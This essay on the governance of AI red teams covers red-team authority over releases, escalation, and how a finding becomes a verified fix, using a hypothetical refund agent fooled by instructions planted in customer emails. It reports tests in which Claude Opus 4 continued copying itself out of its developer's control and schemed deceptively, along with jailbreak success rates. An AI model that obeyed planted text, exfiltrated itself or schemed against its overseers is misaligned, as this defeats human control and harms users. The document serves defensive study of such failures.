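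A red team's influence over managers can matter more than its skill at finding flaws. Suppose a team finds 80% of the serious flaws in a product and candidly reports 90% of those, but managers act on only a quarter of the reports. The company then fixes 18% of the serious flaws (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.25). Finding 95% of the flaws would raise that to about 21%, while getting managers to act on half of the reports would raise it to 36%.

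SR 11-7 also called for a bank to stop using a model if validators found significant deficiencies, or to use it only under very tight constraints, until the deficiencies were resolved. If they were too severe to fix within the model's design, the bank was to reject the model. Risk-control staff were to have the authority to restrict a model's use. They could also allow temporary use before the normal checks were complete, but only with safeguards such as deadlines and limits on use.

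The supervisors did not think complaints from a model's users could replace this process, because users seldom object to errors that benefit them. For example, the retailer's sales staff would soon complain if the refund agent refused honest customers refunds, but they would be much slower to notice if it granted refunds too easily, since that keeps customers happy.

### What replaced SR 11-7

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), issued with two other agencies on April 17, 2026, replaced the 2011 guidance. The new text, also published as the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps effective challenge but rewords it. Challengers now need appropriate expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing and influence to bring about change.

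The new guidance keeps the idea but drops much of the detail about authority. It no longer calls for validators to have explicit authority to escalate findings, or for control staff to have the power to restrict a model. It accepts that a bank with an urgent business need may use a model before validation is complete, provided the bank considers the model's limitations, informs the people affected and sets suitable controls. It also says that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on how the bank organises its risk staff.

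Banks can depart from the guidance without supervisory criticism, but supervisors may still act against legal violations or unsafe practices. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They excluded generative and agentic AI because these systems are new and changing quickly, so an agent like the retailer's would fall outside the guidance even if a bank had built it. According to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), the agencies plan to request information about such systems.

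The 2011 version no longer applies to banks, but it is the better standard for an AI red team because it is more specific about what a team needs to have influence.

### Where AI companies place their red teams

AI companies publish more about what their red teams test than about whom the teams answer to. In its 2024 technical report on the Phi-3 models, Microsoft described an independent red team that examined a model while other staff were still refining it. In 2023, Google described its AI red team as closely aligned with its traditional security red teams, and Nvidia described its own as a mix of security specialists and data scientists. These descriptions suggest the teams are somewhat separate from the people who build the products, but they do not specify who could overrule the testers. OpenAI and Meta have published frameworks for release decisions that do not specify where their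 red teams fit within the company.

Anthropic has published an unusual amount about its testers' competence. In February 2026, it set a goal of finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as complete in October, after the company compared an automated red-teaming system with bounties it had run on its biological weapons safeguards between April and September. The comparison is demanding, although Anthropic judged the result itself. It covers only the competence part of effective challenge, since a system can find many faults without influencing a release.

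Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which Anthropic still listed as current in December, internal experts assess the risks of the company's models every three to six months and draft a report, which other staff criticise. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff who oversees the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. The officer also approves relevant releases between reports. The policy's governance rules do not specify whom the red team reports to, and the policy does not explain what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree.

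After approving a report, they must send it to the board with their decision and the internal feedback. They must also send it to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of Anthropic's directors and has no financial stake in the company. A red team's objections can therefore reach people above the chief executive, but only after the chief executive has decided. The board and the trust have to approve a report in advance only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models create much of the risk anyway. According to Anthropic, since April the trust has also been able to request an outside review and must approve the company's choice of reviewers.

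OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a standing committee, reviews the evidence on dangerous capabilities and recommends what to do. Under the company's 2025 Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse the decision. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework gave a comparable role to internal councils, including one on the safety of very advanced AI, and required an "appropriate corporate governance body" to accept the safety case before general release.

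*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) compared the published frameworks of twelve companies using 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation, nuclear power and finance. Ten companies scored at least 50% for their procedures for deciding whether to proceed, but it was often unclear who had the final say or a veto. Seven scored 10% or less for having people who can challenge management's decisions. Only Anthropic described an executive risk officer in detail, but the researchers could not tell whether the officer makes decisions or checks other people's. The distinction matters because an officer who approved a release is poorly placed to criticise it later.

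| Company | Who reviews or advises | Who decides on release |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2026) | Internal experts and other staff | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI (2025) | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate, though the board can reverse the decision |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Internal safety councils | A governance body that the framework does not always name |
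| Microsoft (2025) | A Chief Responsible AI Officer with loosely defined duties | Designated senior executives |
| Meta (2025) | Staff from several disciplines | A leadership team |
| Nvidia (2025) | Teams responsible for risk management | Unclear |

The entries for Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia rely on Stelling and colleagues, who scored what companies wrote rather than what they did. A company with a vague document may still listen carefully to its testers, and some companies have since revised their frameworks. But none of these published arrangements gives the red team itself the authority to decide whether to release a model.

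Chief executives sometimes hold models back. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In the accompanying essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back". The pause is evidence that Anthropic was willing, but it doesn't show much about whether a red team could have obtained a pause against the chief executive's wishes.

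### Advice, delay and veto

A red team can have three kinds of power over a release. If it can only *advise*, managers don't have to do more than listen. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has this power, with the advantage that its advice goes straight to the company's leaders. If the team can *delay* a release, a serious finding stops the launch until a named senior person has reviewed it and decided what to do. A team with a *veto* can stop the launch until it is satisfied, and nobody in the company can overrule it.

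A red team's power to delay a launch matters when people fail to act on its findings. Suppose the retailer's red team sends its finding to a busy executive, who doesn't read it before the launch date. If the team can only advise, the agent goes live anyway. A team with the power to delay can hold the launch until the executive reads the report, which means the product manager also has a reason to press the executive to read it.

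The stronger argument for a veto is that executives share many of the product manager's motives. They have promised the launch to investors or customers, and missing the date is certain to have consequences, while the flaw may never cause harm. A manager who has to ask for an exception can also wear down an adviser over several weeks. A veto makes arguing pointless and forces the company to fix the flaw or drop the feature.

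The usual objection to giving red teams a veto is that testers see only one side of the decision. Suppose that repairing a flaw in a retailer's refund agent would take four weeks and cost $200,000 in lost savings. If there is a 30% chance that thieves would find the flaw during those weeks and steal $1 million, launching now has an expected cost of $300,000, so the company should wait. If the chance is only 10%, the expected cost is $100,000 and it should launch. A red team judged only on fraud would want to wait in both cases, while a product manager judged only on the launch date would want to launch. The decision should go to someone who answers for both costs, which favours letting the red team delay a launch but not veto it.

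This reasoning works as long as the retailer bears the loss. If the agent could also reveal customers' bank details, much of the harm would fall on people whose losses don't appear in the company's accounts, and a senior executive could be as biased as the product manager. The case for a veto is strongest here, but the same argument also supports giving the decision to someone outside the company.

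A veto can also make testing worse. If every "severe" rating stops a launch, managers will put more pressure on testers over their ratings, and a tester who wants to avoid conflict may settle for "moderate". Developers may show the team less of their work. A red team that has approved a release also faces the self-review threat described in the accountants' code whenever it tests the product again.

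For most products, the power to delay seems the best compromise, if the company agrees on the severity criteria beforehand and the senior reviewer must give written reasons for launching anyway. A veto makes more sense for a few failures the company has already decided it will never accept. The retailer's board could rule, for example, that no agent may send money to an account the customer has not verified. The red team would then only have to show that the agent breaks the rule, which requires much less business judgement.

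Someone should also check how often managers overrule the testers. SR 11-7 made internal auditors responsible for ensuring that effective challenge took place. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) say such auditors could examine release gates and the powers to override them at AI companies. They expect audits of governance to disrupt releases less than audits of models do, and to stay valid for longer. But they cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, so an annual audit would review about three releases after the fact.

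### An escalation ladder for the refund agent

A red team with the power to delay still needs to know whom to approach and what to do if that person fails to act. Charnock and colleagues set out four escalation steps for embedded evaluators, and an in-house team could use most of them.

The lowest step is to have no formal procedure. Testers give their findings to the developer, which handles them as it normally would. This needs no setup and can work well with a willing developer. METR's published account of its March pilot at Anthropic describes no process to follow if Anthropic declined to fix a fault, although Anthropic acted quickly on some serious ones. At the retailer, the testers would email the product manager, who might add the flaw to a list of work for after the launch.

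The next step is to require *a designated senior employee* to review the findings and be accountable for the company's response. This takes the decision away from the team whose work is being criticized. The senior employee may still want to play down bad news, or may lack the standing to impose an expensive delay. The retailer could choose its chief risk officer, who answers for fraud losses and doesn't run the refund project.

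*An independent oversight body*, usually the board or one of its committees, sits above the officer. It can act when the officer will not or cannot, but only if it has real authority and everyone knows which problems should reach it. Charnock and colleagues do not specify these thresholds. The retailer could send its audit committee any flaw that might cost more than $500,000, along with any severe flaw that the risk officer wants to accept. An in-house team can see that nobody has changed the code, whereas outside evaluators may not learn until their next visit that the company ignored them.

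The highest step is *a government body*, which may be able to investigate or order repairs. Charnock and colleagues would reserve this step for especially serious cases, such as possible legal violations or imminent safety threats, and would let the evaluator send officials a largely unredacted report. They recognise that this could make companies less willing to invite evaluators. The refund flaw probably wouldn't qualify if it only cost the retailer money, but it might if the agent were also exposing customers' data and the board had decided to launch anyway. An employee who went to the authorities would need legal protection, which depends on whistleblower law.

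Escalation also has to fit within the time left before launch. Suppose the product manager has two working days to respond, the risk officer three and the audit committee five. Together they can use all ten working days before the launch, and any delay would put the agent in front of customers while the committee was still reading. The retailer could shorten the deadlines, but it would be safer to pause the countdown to launch whenever a severe finding is being escalated. Unless a red team can at least delay the launch, it can follow every step correctly and still fail to get a decision in time.

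### The Pentagon's test office

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation has formal authority to check whether new weapons work in realistic conditions. Congress created the post in 1983 because it did not trust the armed services to judge their own weapons. The president appoints the Director with the Senate's consent, and the Director can by law give views to the Secretary of Defense without any other official's approval. The Director also reports to Congress every year.

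Under Title 10 of the US Code, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation must approve the plans for operational tests of major weapons. A major programme generally can't move to full production until the Director has reported on whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The report doesn't have to be favourable, so the Pentagon can go ahead with a weapon that did badly. The Director can therefore delay full production but not veto it. This power is stronger than most powers to delay because Congress, which controls the money, also sees the report.

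In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its previous size, and ended its contractor support. He called the work being cut redundant and not required by law, and expected the cuts to save about $300 million a year. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, objected that such a small staff might not be able to oversee critical programmes properly.

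The order did not change the Director's legal duties or reporting line. But the office had been overseeing more than 200 programmes, so a staff of 46 would have more than four programmes each, even if all of them worked on oversight. Supporters of the cuts could reply that the armed services also test their weapons and that some of the office's work duplicated theirs. Still, a superior who can't legally silence a tester may be able to limit how much the tester can examine. A red team's charter should therefore protect its staffing as well as its right to be heard.

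### NASA's technical authority after Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on February 1, 2003, killing all seven astronauts. Foam from the fuel tank had damaged a wing during launch. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers asked for images of the wing, but managers did not obtain them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA's safety staff depended on funding from the programmes they were supposed to check, much as the National Research Council had observed ten years earlier.

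The Board recommended a technical authority, independent of the Shuttle programme, to control technical requirements and all waivers to them. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. NASA first tried a central authority, then divided the role among its engineering, safety and medical staff, who report through a chain of command outside the project. A project manager who wants to depart from a technical requirement needs their agreement. If they refuse, the disagreement moves up both chains of command and can reach NASA's Administrator.

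In 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its chief of safety both recommended against launching the space shuttle Discovery because foam could still come off part of its external tank. The Administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. The two officials recorded their objections but did not appeal, because the crew could take shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle were damaged. Discovery flew in July and returned safely.

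One safe flight can't prove that Griffin was right, because many shuttles had lost foam and flown safely before Columbia. But the decision process was much better than in 2003. The objection came from people whose careers did not depend on the Shuttle's schedule, it reached the person in charge before the launch, and that person openly took responsibility for the risk. NASA's technical authorities could make the Administrator decide, and a power to delay would give the retailer's red team roughly the same ability.

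### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Escalation rules help only if people can use them without losing their jobs. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company and the researchers disagree about why, as Chan (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

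OpenAI called it a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details.

The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said he was told he had been dismissed because of how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. The three feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

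The public evidence isn't enough to tell which account is right. Someone who works on safety can also mishandle confidential information, and a company can enforce a genuine rule more strictly against people who annoy it. These dismissals also weren't a clear case of punishment for a red-team finding, since neither side has said that a particular test result caused them.

There is a gap in the protection of people who help testers. Charnock and colleagues recommend a legal safe harbour, a promise by the developer not to take action against outside evaluators who work in good faith within the agreed scope. That promise would have covered METR's staff but not an OpenAI employee who answered their questions. Outside evaluators depend on such employees to tell them what the documents leave out. Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, an employee who is unsure which details are safe to share now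 has a good reason to say less.

Anthropic's policy offers more explicit protection, at least on paper. Staff can anonymously report possible breaches of the policy to any of several recipients, including an executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The board receives quarterly updates on these reports, and the company promises to protect those who make them from retaliation. But a tester who objects only that managers have underrated a flaw may not be reporting a breach. The promise also does little to resolve a dispute like OpenAI's, in which the employer gives a different reason for the dismissal and is the only party that has seen all the evidence.

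The retailer could reduce the problem by writing down in advance what its testers may share with the bank's evaluators and whom they should ask when unsure. It could also require the board's audit committee to approve the dismissal of any tester who has a serious finding open. A tester who had really leaked customers' data would still lose their job, but the product manager's superiors could no longer make that decision alone.

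## The steps from a finding to a verified fix

Suppose the red team's finding reaches the retailer's audit committee, and the committee postpones the launch. The refund agent still has the flaw. Someone has to work out why a customer's email can trigger a payment, change the agent and show that the change works, while the product manager keeps asking when the launch can go ahead.

AI developers have no standard procedure for getting from a finding to a verified fix. Banks and nuclear plants have their own repair rules, but the procedure medical device makers follow is easier to apply to the refund agent because it starts with a faulty product and ends with a check that the repair has lasted.

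### A procedure from medical devices

ISO 13485 is an international standard for how medical device manufacturers manage quality. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has included it in its device rules since February 2, 2026, according to the agency's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* (2026). The FDA's *Program 7382.850*, a manual for its inspectors, states that the standard now has the force of law in the United States.

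*ISO 13485:2016 REFERENCE* reproduces clause 8.5.2 on corrective action, which requires a manufacturer to remove the cause of a fault so that the fault does not recur. The manufacturer must act without undue delay and in proportion to the fault's effects. It needs a written procedure for reviewing faults, finding their causes, judging whether to act, planning and carrying out the action, verifying that it does no harm, and reviewing whether it worked. Under another clause, the manufacturer must keep anyone from using or shipping a faulty product by mistake.

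The standard does not include a role for a red team. With a red team added and a formal decision at the end, the process has nine steps.

| Step | Red team | Developer | Who has the final say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | Writes the finding and keeps the evidence | Adds facts about the system | Red team |
| Rate | Applies criteria agreed before the test | Can object in writing | Red team |
| Contain | Checks that the stopgap holds | Restricts or switches off the function | Developer |
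| Find the cause | Supplies evidence and questions the explanation | Leads the investigation | Developer |
| Decide | Comments on the options | Proposes a repair | A senior person outside the project |
| Act | Stays out of the design | Builds the repair | Developer |
| Check for harm | Looks for new weaknesses | Tests ordinary use | Both |
| Check that it works | Attacks the repaired system | Supplies the repaired system | Red team |
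| Close | Recommends closure or objects | Supplies the records | A senior person outside the project |

The developer does most of the work of fixing a finding, because its engineers know the system and control it. It should not make the final decision on the severity rating, the retest or closure, because it would then be judging its own product.

### Recording, rating and containing the flaw

A red team should write up its own findings, so that the developer cannot soften them. The record should identify the agent's version and settings and list every attempt, including failures, so that readers can calculate the success rate. In this case, the team sent 200 emails with planted text, and 12 of them triggered a payment.

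The rating should reflect how widespread a fault is as well as how much damage it can do. The Global Harmonization Task Force's *Quality management system* (2010), a guide by device regulators and manufacturers, gives the example of a research report that lacks a supplier's details. If only the supplier's number is missing, from a single report, the company can leave the report alone. If the name is missing too, someone should correct the report. If many reports have the same gap, the company should investigate why. Similarly, the red team should check whether the retailer's other agents also act on planted text. An agent that changes delivery addresses might have the same flaw, and the finding would then concern how the retailer builds agents.

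Containment often has to begin before anyone understands the cause. The Task Force's examples include stopping shipments and warning customers. Postponing the launch contains the refund flaw for now. If the agent were already live, the retailer could switch off automatic payments and send every claim to a clerk. The developer should make the containment decision alone, because speed matters more here than independence.

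A stopgap can easily become permanent. Suppose the engineers block every email that contains the planted sentence. This correction may be sensible for a few days, but the pressure to do more disappears once the test emails stop working. The retailer could give each stopgap an expiry date, after which automatic payments stay off until the engineers make a proper repair.

### Finding the cause and choosing a repair

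Investigators often trace a failure to its causes by repeatedly asking why. The agent paid because it treated text in an email as an instruction. The instruction led to a payment because the agent could use the payment system without any other check. It had that access because the engineers had copied a human clerk's permissions. Nobody objected because the design review did not cover what a stranger's text could make the agent do.

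The answers lead to different repairs. Training the model to ignore such instructions addresses the first. Changing what the agent may do based on an email addresses the second and third, so it counts as corrective action. For example, a separate program could check every refund against the order record. Adding a question to the design review might keep the next agent from having the same flaw.

The engineers should lead this investigation, but they may be tempted to stop at the cause that is easiest to fix. The red team can check their explanation by testing what follows from it. For example, if the engineers blame one unusual phrase, attack emails without that phrase should not trigger payments. If they still do, the explanation is wrong or incomplete.

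The Task Force advises investigators to expect several causes and to set an end point so that the work does not drag on. It suggests that removing the causes of 80% of the effects probably deals with the significant ones. This is reasonable for a factory, where faults occur more or less by accident, but it's a poor guide to security because attackers will use whichever weaknesses remain.

Once the cause is reasonably clear, someone has to decide whether to repair the flaw, drop the feature or accept the risk. *Risk acceptance* is a recorded decision by a named person to leave a known weakness unrepaired. The person who decides should be accountable for both fraud and delay, for the reasons given in the previous section.

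Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, the report released with the model, gives the company's reasons for leaving one weakness largely in place. When test scenarios led the model to believe it had already begun copying itself out of the company's control, it generally continued. Anthropic added training against this very late, so the behaviour largely remained in the final model. The company saw no immediate threat, because it expected its security to stop such an attempt and because its models generally avoided starting one. Publishing these reasons lets outsiders challenge them, but a full risk acceptance would also name the person responsible and set a date for reconsidering the decision.

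If the decision is to repair, the work needs an owner and a deadline. Under the FDA's *Nonconformity and corrective action procedure*, for example, the regulators who run an international audit programme for device makers log a target date and a responsible person for each action they take to correct their own mistakes.

### Checking that the repair does no harm

A repair can stop the attack and still make the product worse. Suppose the new program holds any refund that doesn't match the order record, and 2% of honest claims fail to match because of clerical errors. If the retailer handles 10,000 honest claims a month, 200 of them will be delayed. The engineers can estimate the delays before launch by running a few thousand old, honest claims through the repaired system.

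Repairs can also create weaknesses. If 200 customers complain every month, the retailer may let clerks override the program, and thieves may then try to fool the clerks. In the FDA training course *Measurement, Analysis and Improvement Process*, Lewandowski-Walker tells auditors to verify that a manufacturer has assessed the new hazards whenever corrective action changes a design.

The Task Force wants people who know the product to verify a repair before the company adopts it. That is a good reason for the engineers to test first, since they can see most quickly whether they built what they intended. But they are less likely to notice an attack they didn't think of while designing the repair, so the red team should then do a *retest*, a new attempt to produce the failure.

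### How many failed attacks are enough

Before the repair, 12 of the 200 emails worked, a success rate of 6%. Suppose the red team sends 200 new emails after the repair and none works. The repair has evidently lowered the success rate, because if it were still 6%, the chance of 200 failures in a row would be about four in a million (0.94^200).

Even after 200 straight failures, the attack's true success rate may still be well above zero. At 95% confidence, its upper limit is the rate *p* at which 200 straight failures would happen one time in twenty. Solving (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives a *p* of about 1.5%, or roughly three divided by the number of failed attempts. A thief who sent 1,000 similar emails could therefore still expect as many as 15 payments, compared with about 60 before the repair.

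To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the team needs about 3,000 attempts with no successes. If one email gets through, the team needs about 4,750 attempts to support the same claim. At five minutes each, 3,000 emails would take one person 250 hours. Software can generate and send them much faster, but if they are small variations on ten ideas, the evidence they provide is closer to that from ten tests than from 3,000.

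The acceptable success rate depends on how much harm each successful attack does. If thieves send 5,000 emails a year and each success costs the retailer $100, the retailer loses $7,500 a year at a 1.5% success rate, which may not justify thousands of further tests. If each success exposed a customer's bank details, the retailer would want far stronger evidence. The people who approve the repair should set the target before the retest, because afterwards it is tempting to accept whatever rate the team achieved. The Task Force likewise puts the criteria for judging effectiveness in the original plan.

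A retest needs new attacks. If the engineers had only blocked the twelve sentences that worked, the original 200 emails would all fail, even if reworded emails succeeded as often as before. The old emails are still worth keeping, because rerunning them is a quick way to check whether a later change has undone the fix.

### Attackers who adapt

The calculation assumes that future attacks resemble the test emails and that each attempt is independent of the others. But thieves learn from each refusal, and when an email works, they send it again.

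Suppose that one wording in a thousand works every time and the rest never work. A thief who sends 5,000 emails with randomly chosen wordings will collect about five payments, or $500. A thief who finds the successful wording after 1,000 attempts and uses it for the other 4,000 will collect about $400,000. Both are attacking a system where 0.1% of attacks succeeded in the red team's retest.

A better retest against such attackers would give the red team the design of the repair and a fixed amount of time to defeat it. The team could then report the effort it spent as well as a success rate. For example, two experienced testers who knew the design might fail to obtain a payment in 80 hours and set off dozens of alarms while trying. That wouldn't prove that nobody could succeed in 100 hours, but the retailer would know what sort of attacker the agent can withstand.

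A fix outside the model is easier to retest. If a separate program controls every payment, the red team can inspect its code and check whether any route to a payment bypasses it. Such a program normally produces the same output for the same input, so testing each route carefully can reveal more than sending thousands more test emails. A daily limit on refunds would also cap the loss if the team missed something.

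### Closing the finding

*Closure* is the formal decision that a finding needs no further work. A successful retest is a good reason to launch the agent, but it only weakly supports closing the finding, because the repaired agent hasn't yet dealt with real customers or thieves. The Task Force tells manufacturers to gather data on a repair's effectiveness over a period of time. If the repair fails, the investigation starts again.

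The retailer could keep the finding open for three months after launch while someone compares a random sample of refunds with the order records. Lewandowski-Walker advises auditors to look for problems that continued after a repair and problems that began after it. The retailer should check for both, because a repair that stopped false refunds might have started blocking real ones.

The Task Force considers the number of actions opened and closed insufficient for judging whether the process works. Managers may still prefer to count closed findings, because the number is easy to report. By that count, a team that closed 40 findings in a month by blocking 40 sentences would look more productive than one that spent the month changing how agents get access to money.

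### What is different about repairing an AI model

The quickest way to repair a model is often to train it to respond correctly to the red team's successful attacks. A good score on those attacks may then show only that the model has learned those examples.

Anthropic had a related problem with Claude Opus 4. The training data included about 150,000 published transcripts from one of its own experiments, in which a model faced a fictional conflict with its developer. An early version of Opus 4 sometimes treated details of the fiction as real. Anthropic mostly fixed this by training the model further on prompts from the experiment, with answers based on an older model's behaviour. Because the transcripts had been in the training data, the company could no longer rely on tests related to that experiment. The extra training was a correction. Anthropic also began adding markers to transcripts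 it publishes so that developers can keep them out of future training data, which is closer to corrective action.

A small overlap between tests and training may do little damage. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) discloses that the company made a few dozen training prompts for Opus 4 with the same tool it used to audit the model. The company was confident that later audits remained valid, partly because the tool invents new scenarios each time and partly because the prompts had no appreciable effect on the model, even in the areas they targeted. These reasons are plausible, but the lack of effect also means that the prompts fixed nothing. A red team can avoid the overlap by keeping some attacks out of training. The retailer's testers could give the engineers six of the twelve successful emails to study and save the other six for the retest.

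Faults can also return when the model changes. In one test, a method of getting around safeguards that Anthropic's researchers had published succeeded against Opus 4 about 25% of the time, almost exactly its success rate against two earlier Claude models. Anthropic said its most important protections did not depend on the model resisting such attacks, because it had placed further safeguards outside the model.

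The retailer probably rents its model from a supplier that may replace it several times a year. A retest of 3,000 emails on the old version would then be weak evidence about the new one. The retailer should repeat the tests for every closed finding when the model changes, and reopen any finding whose test fails. A payment check outside the model would stay in place through these changes, which is another reason to prefer it.

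Sometimes nobody can find the cause. Device regulators allow for this, and the Task Force asks for a root cause only "whenever possible". If the retailer's engineers know that extra training reduced the failures but not why the failures occurred, they have made a correction. Calling it corrective action would hide the chance that the failures will recur. The engineers can still limit the damage by restricting what the agent can do, and they can keep the finding open while they watch for further failures.

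### Apollo Research's advice on Claude Opus 4

Tracing a fault and confirming its repair can be hard, as it was with an early version of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic hired Apollo Research to test whether this version would deceive people or sabotage their work. Apollo found more strategic deception in it than in any other leading model it had studied, and advised Anthropic not to release it or use it internally.

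Anthropic had seen much the same behaviour in its own tests. It thought this happened mainly because the early version followed harmful instructions too readily. While investigating, the company found it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset containing harmful system prompts (standing instructions at the start of a conversation). It did not think this mistake explained everything, and the fix took several kinds of changes to its training methods.

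Putting a missing dataset back is a correction. Corrective action would also address why nobody noticed it was missing, perhaps by adding an automatic check before each training run to confirm that every intended dataset is there.

Some of Anthropic's own tests showed a large improvement. Early versions of the model almost always complied when asked to run applications that would deceive their users, such as one selling sham medical products. The final model complied much less often, at about the same rate as previous Claude models.

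Anthropic released the final model without results from Apollo's tests on it. Based on similar tests of its own, Anthropic believed that the model now behaved roughly like other models in use. A commenter in the online discussion *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* called it a "strange choice" not to hire Apollo again for the final version, but thought that companies that neither admit such risks nor try to reduce them behave far worse.

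Apollo then tested the released model and, with Anthropic's permission, published the comparison in *More Capable Models Are Better At In-Context Scheming* (2025). The rate of scheming fell by about half when the tests gave the model no goal, or gave it one without pressing it to succeed. The rate did not change significantly when the instructions told the model that only its goal mattered. Even the lower rate was higher than that of any Anthropic Sonnet model in the comparison. The fix had therefore partly worked, and the public learned this only after the release.

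These tests have serious limits. Anthropic noted that most of the scenarios told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", and that some contained obviously artificial details. Apollo Research acknowledged that its tests mix a model's ability to scheme with its inclination to scheme, and that the results are hard to turn into advice about real use. It remained unsure whether its recommendation was right or too cautious, because it had not known how Anthropic trained the model or what protections would surround it.

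Apollo also published that it wished it had advised the developer to investigate where the behaviour came from and do more safety training before using the model internally or releasing it. This advice is more useful because someone can later check whether the developer did both.

Anthropic reports that Apollo had not shared the full details of its tests. This probably made the later comparison more trustworthy, since Anthropic could not easily have trained the model to pass them. It may also have made the cause harder to find. A red team faces the same tradeoff when it decides how many of its successful attacks to share.

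### Government tests of ChatGPT Agent

OpenAI worked more closely with its outside testers in 2025. *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested ChatGPT Agent. The product can operate a computer and use websites on a person's behalf.

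In July, CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws that could have let a skilled attacker take over the computer the agent was using. The testers at first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless, but after further work they demonstrated an attack that succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report.

If CAISI had accepted its first impression, OpenAI might have had little reason to hurry. Testers should therefore be able to raise a finding's rating as they learn more, and a developer shouldn't close a finding just because another protection seems to cover it. OpenAI made the repair impressively fast but gave no retest figures for it.

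The UK institute's work lasted longer and included repeated retests. From May until GPT-5's release in August, its staff tested OpenAI's protections against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. They attacked prototypes, OpenAI strengthened the protections, and they attacked again. The two teams met roughly once a week.

The institute produced more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product's engineering, some to change how it enforced its policies, and others to retrain the classifiers that look for dangerous content. OpenAI also tested its improved monitoring against attacks the institute had found.

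According to OpenAI, the institute considered the protections substantially stronger by the end. Getting past the whole system now required sophisticated techniques, and anyone developing them would set off many alarms. OpenAI expected those alarms to lead to a ban before a real attacker succeeded. The effort an attacker would need is more informative here than a success rate, because the testers adapted to each repair.

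OpenAI also gave the testers internal information and switched off its system for banning suspicious accounts, so some of the flaws they found would have been much harder for an outsider to discover. That is a reason to rate those flaws somewhat lower but not to ignore them, since an attacker may have more time than a government tester.

Most of the public evidence for these repairs comes from OpenAI, the company that made them. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), a short statement from the US standards agency that houses CAISI, confirms that the work led to security improvements and refers readers to the companies for details. The UK AI Security Institute did the same. If each institute had published a short retest report, leaving out details that would help an attacker, readers could have relied less on OpenAI's account.

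### Reports from people without a contract

A customer who notices that the refund agent obeys planted text has no contract, inside access or weekly meeting with the engineers, and may not know where to report the problem. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security organisations and AI incident databases. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to did not know about the existing options, including those at OpenAI and Anthropic. People often publish ways round a model's safeguards on social media instead, sometimes irresponsibly.

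Only three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports. Nine allow public disclosure, and eight coordinate with other organisations. These terms matter more to an outsider than to a contractor. Someone who fears a lawsuit or an angry employer may stay silent without anonymity, and the prospect of publication is often the only way an outsider can push an unresponsive developer to act.

The forms also differ in length. One of OpenAI's has seven fields, while the form for MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has 53. A short form encourages people to report, but it may leave engineers unable to reproduce the flaw. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version and how the person reporting the flaw accessed it, such as through a website or another company's product. Most reporting systems ask only for the model's name or leave the rest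 to an open text box.

A report can also fall outside a programme's scope. Google distinguishes four kinds of prompt attack but accepts only three in its vulnerability programme, and it sends reports of prohibited content elsewhere. An outsider may therefore send a good report of a real flaw to the wrong place.

Flaws that affect several developers are even harder to report, because recipients do not normally pass reports on. The person who found the flaw has to contact each company and fill in a different form for each. One company's repair may not be enough, since the training-data weakness that OpenAI patched later turned up in Google's models.

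Longpre and colleagues propose a shared form, called FLARE-AI, that produces one standard report and can send it to several developers, security organisations and databases at once. They developed it with advice from 49 experts at 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The form could make the first step, recording the flaw, much easier. The developer would still rate the report, look for the flaw's cause and decide when to close the report, usually without any red team to object.

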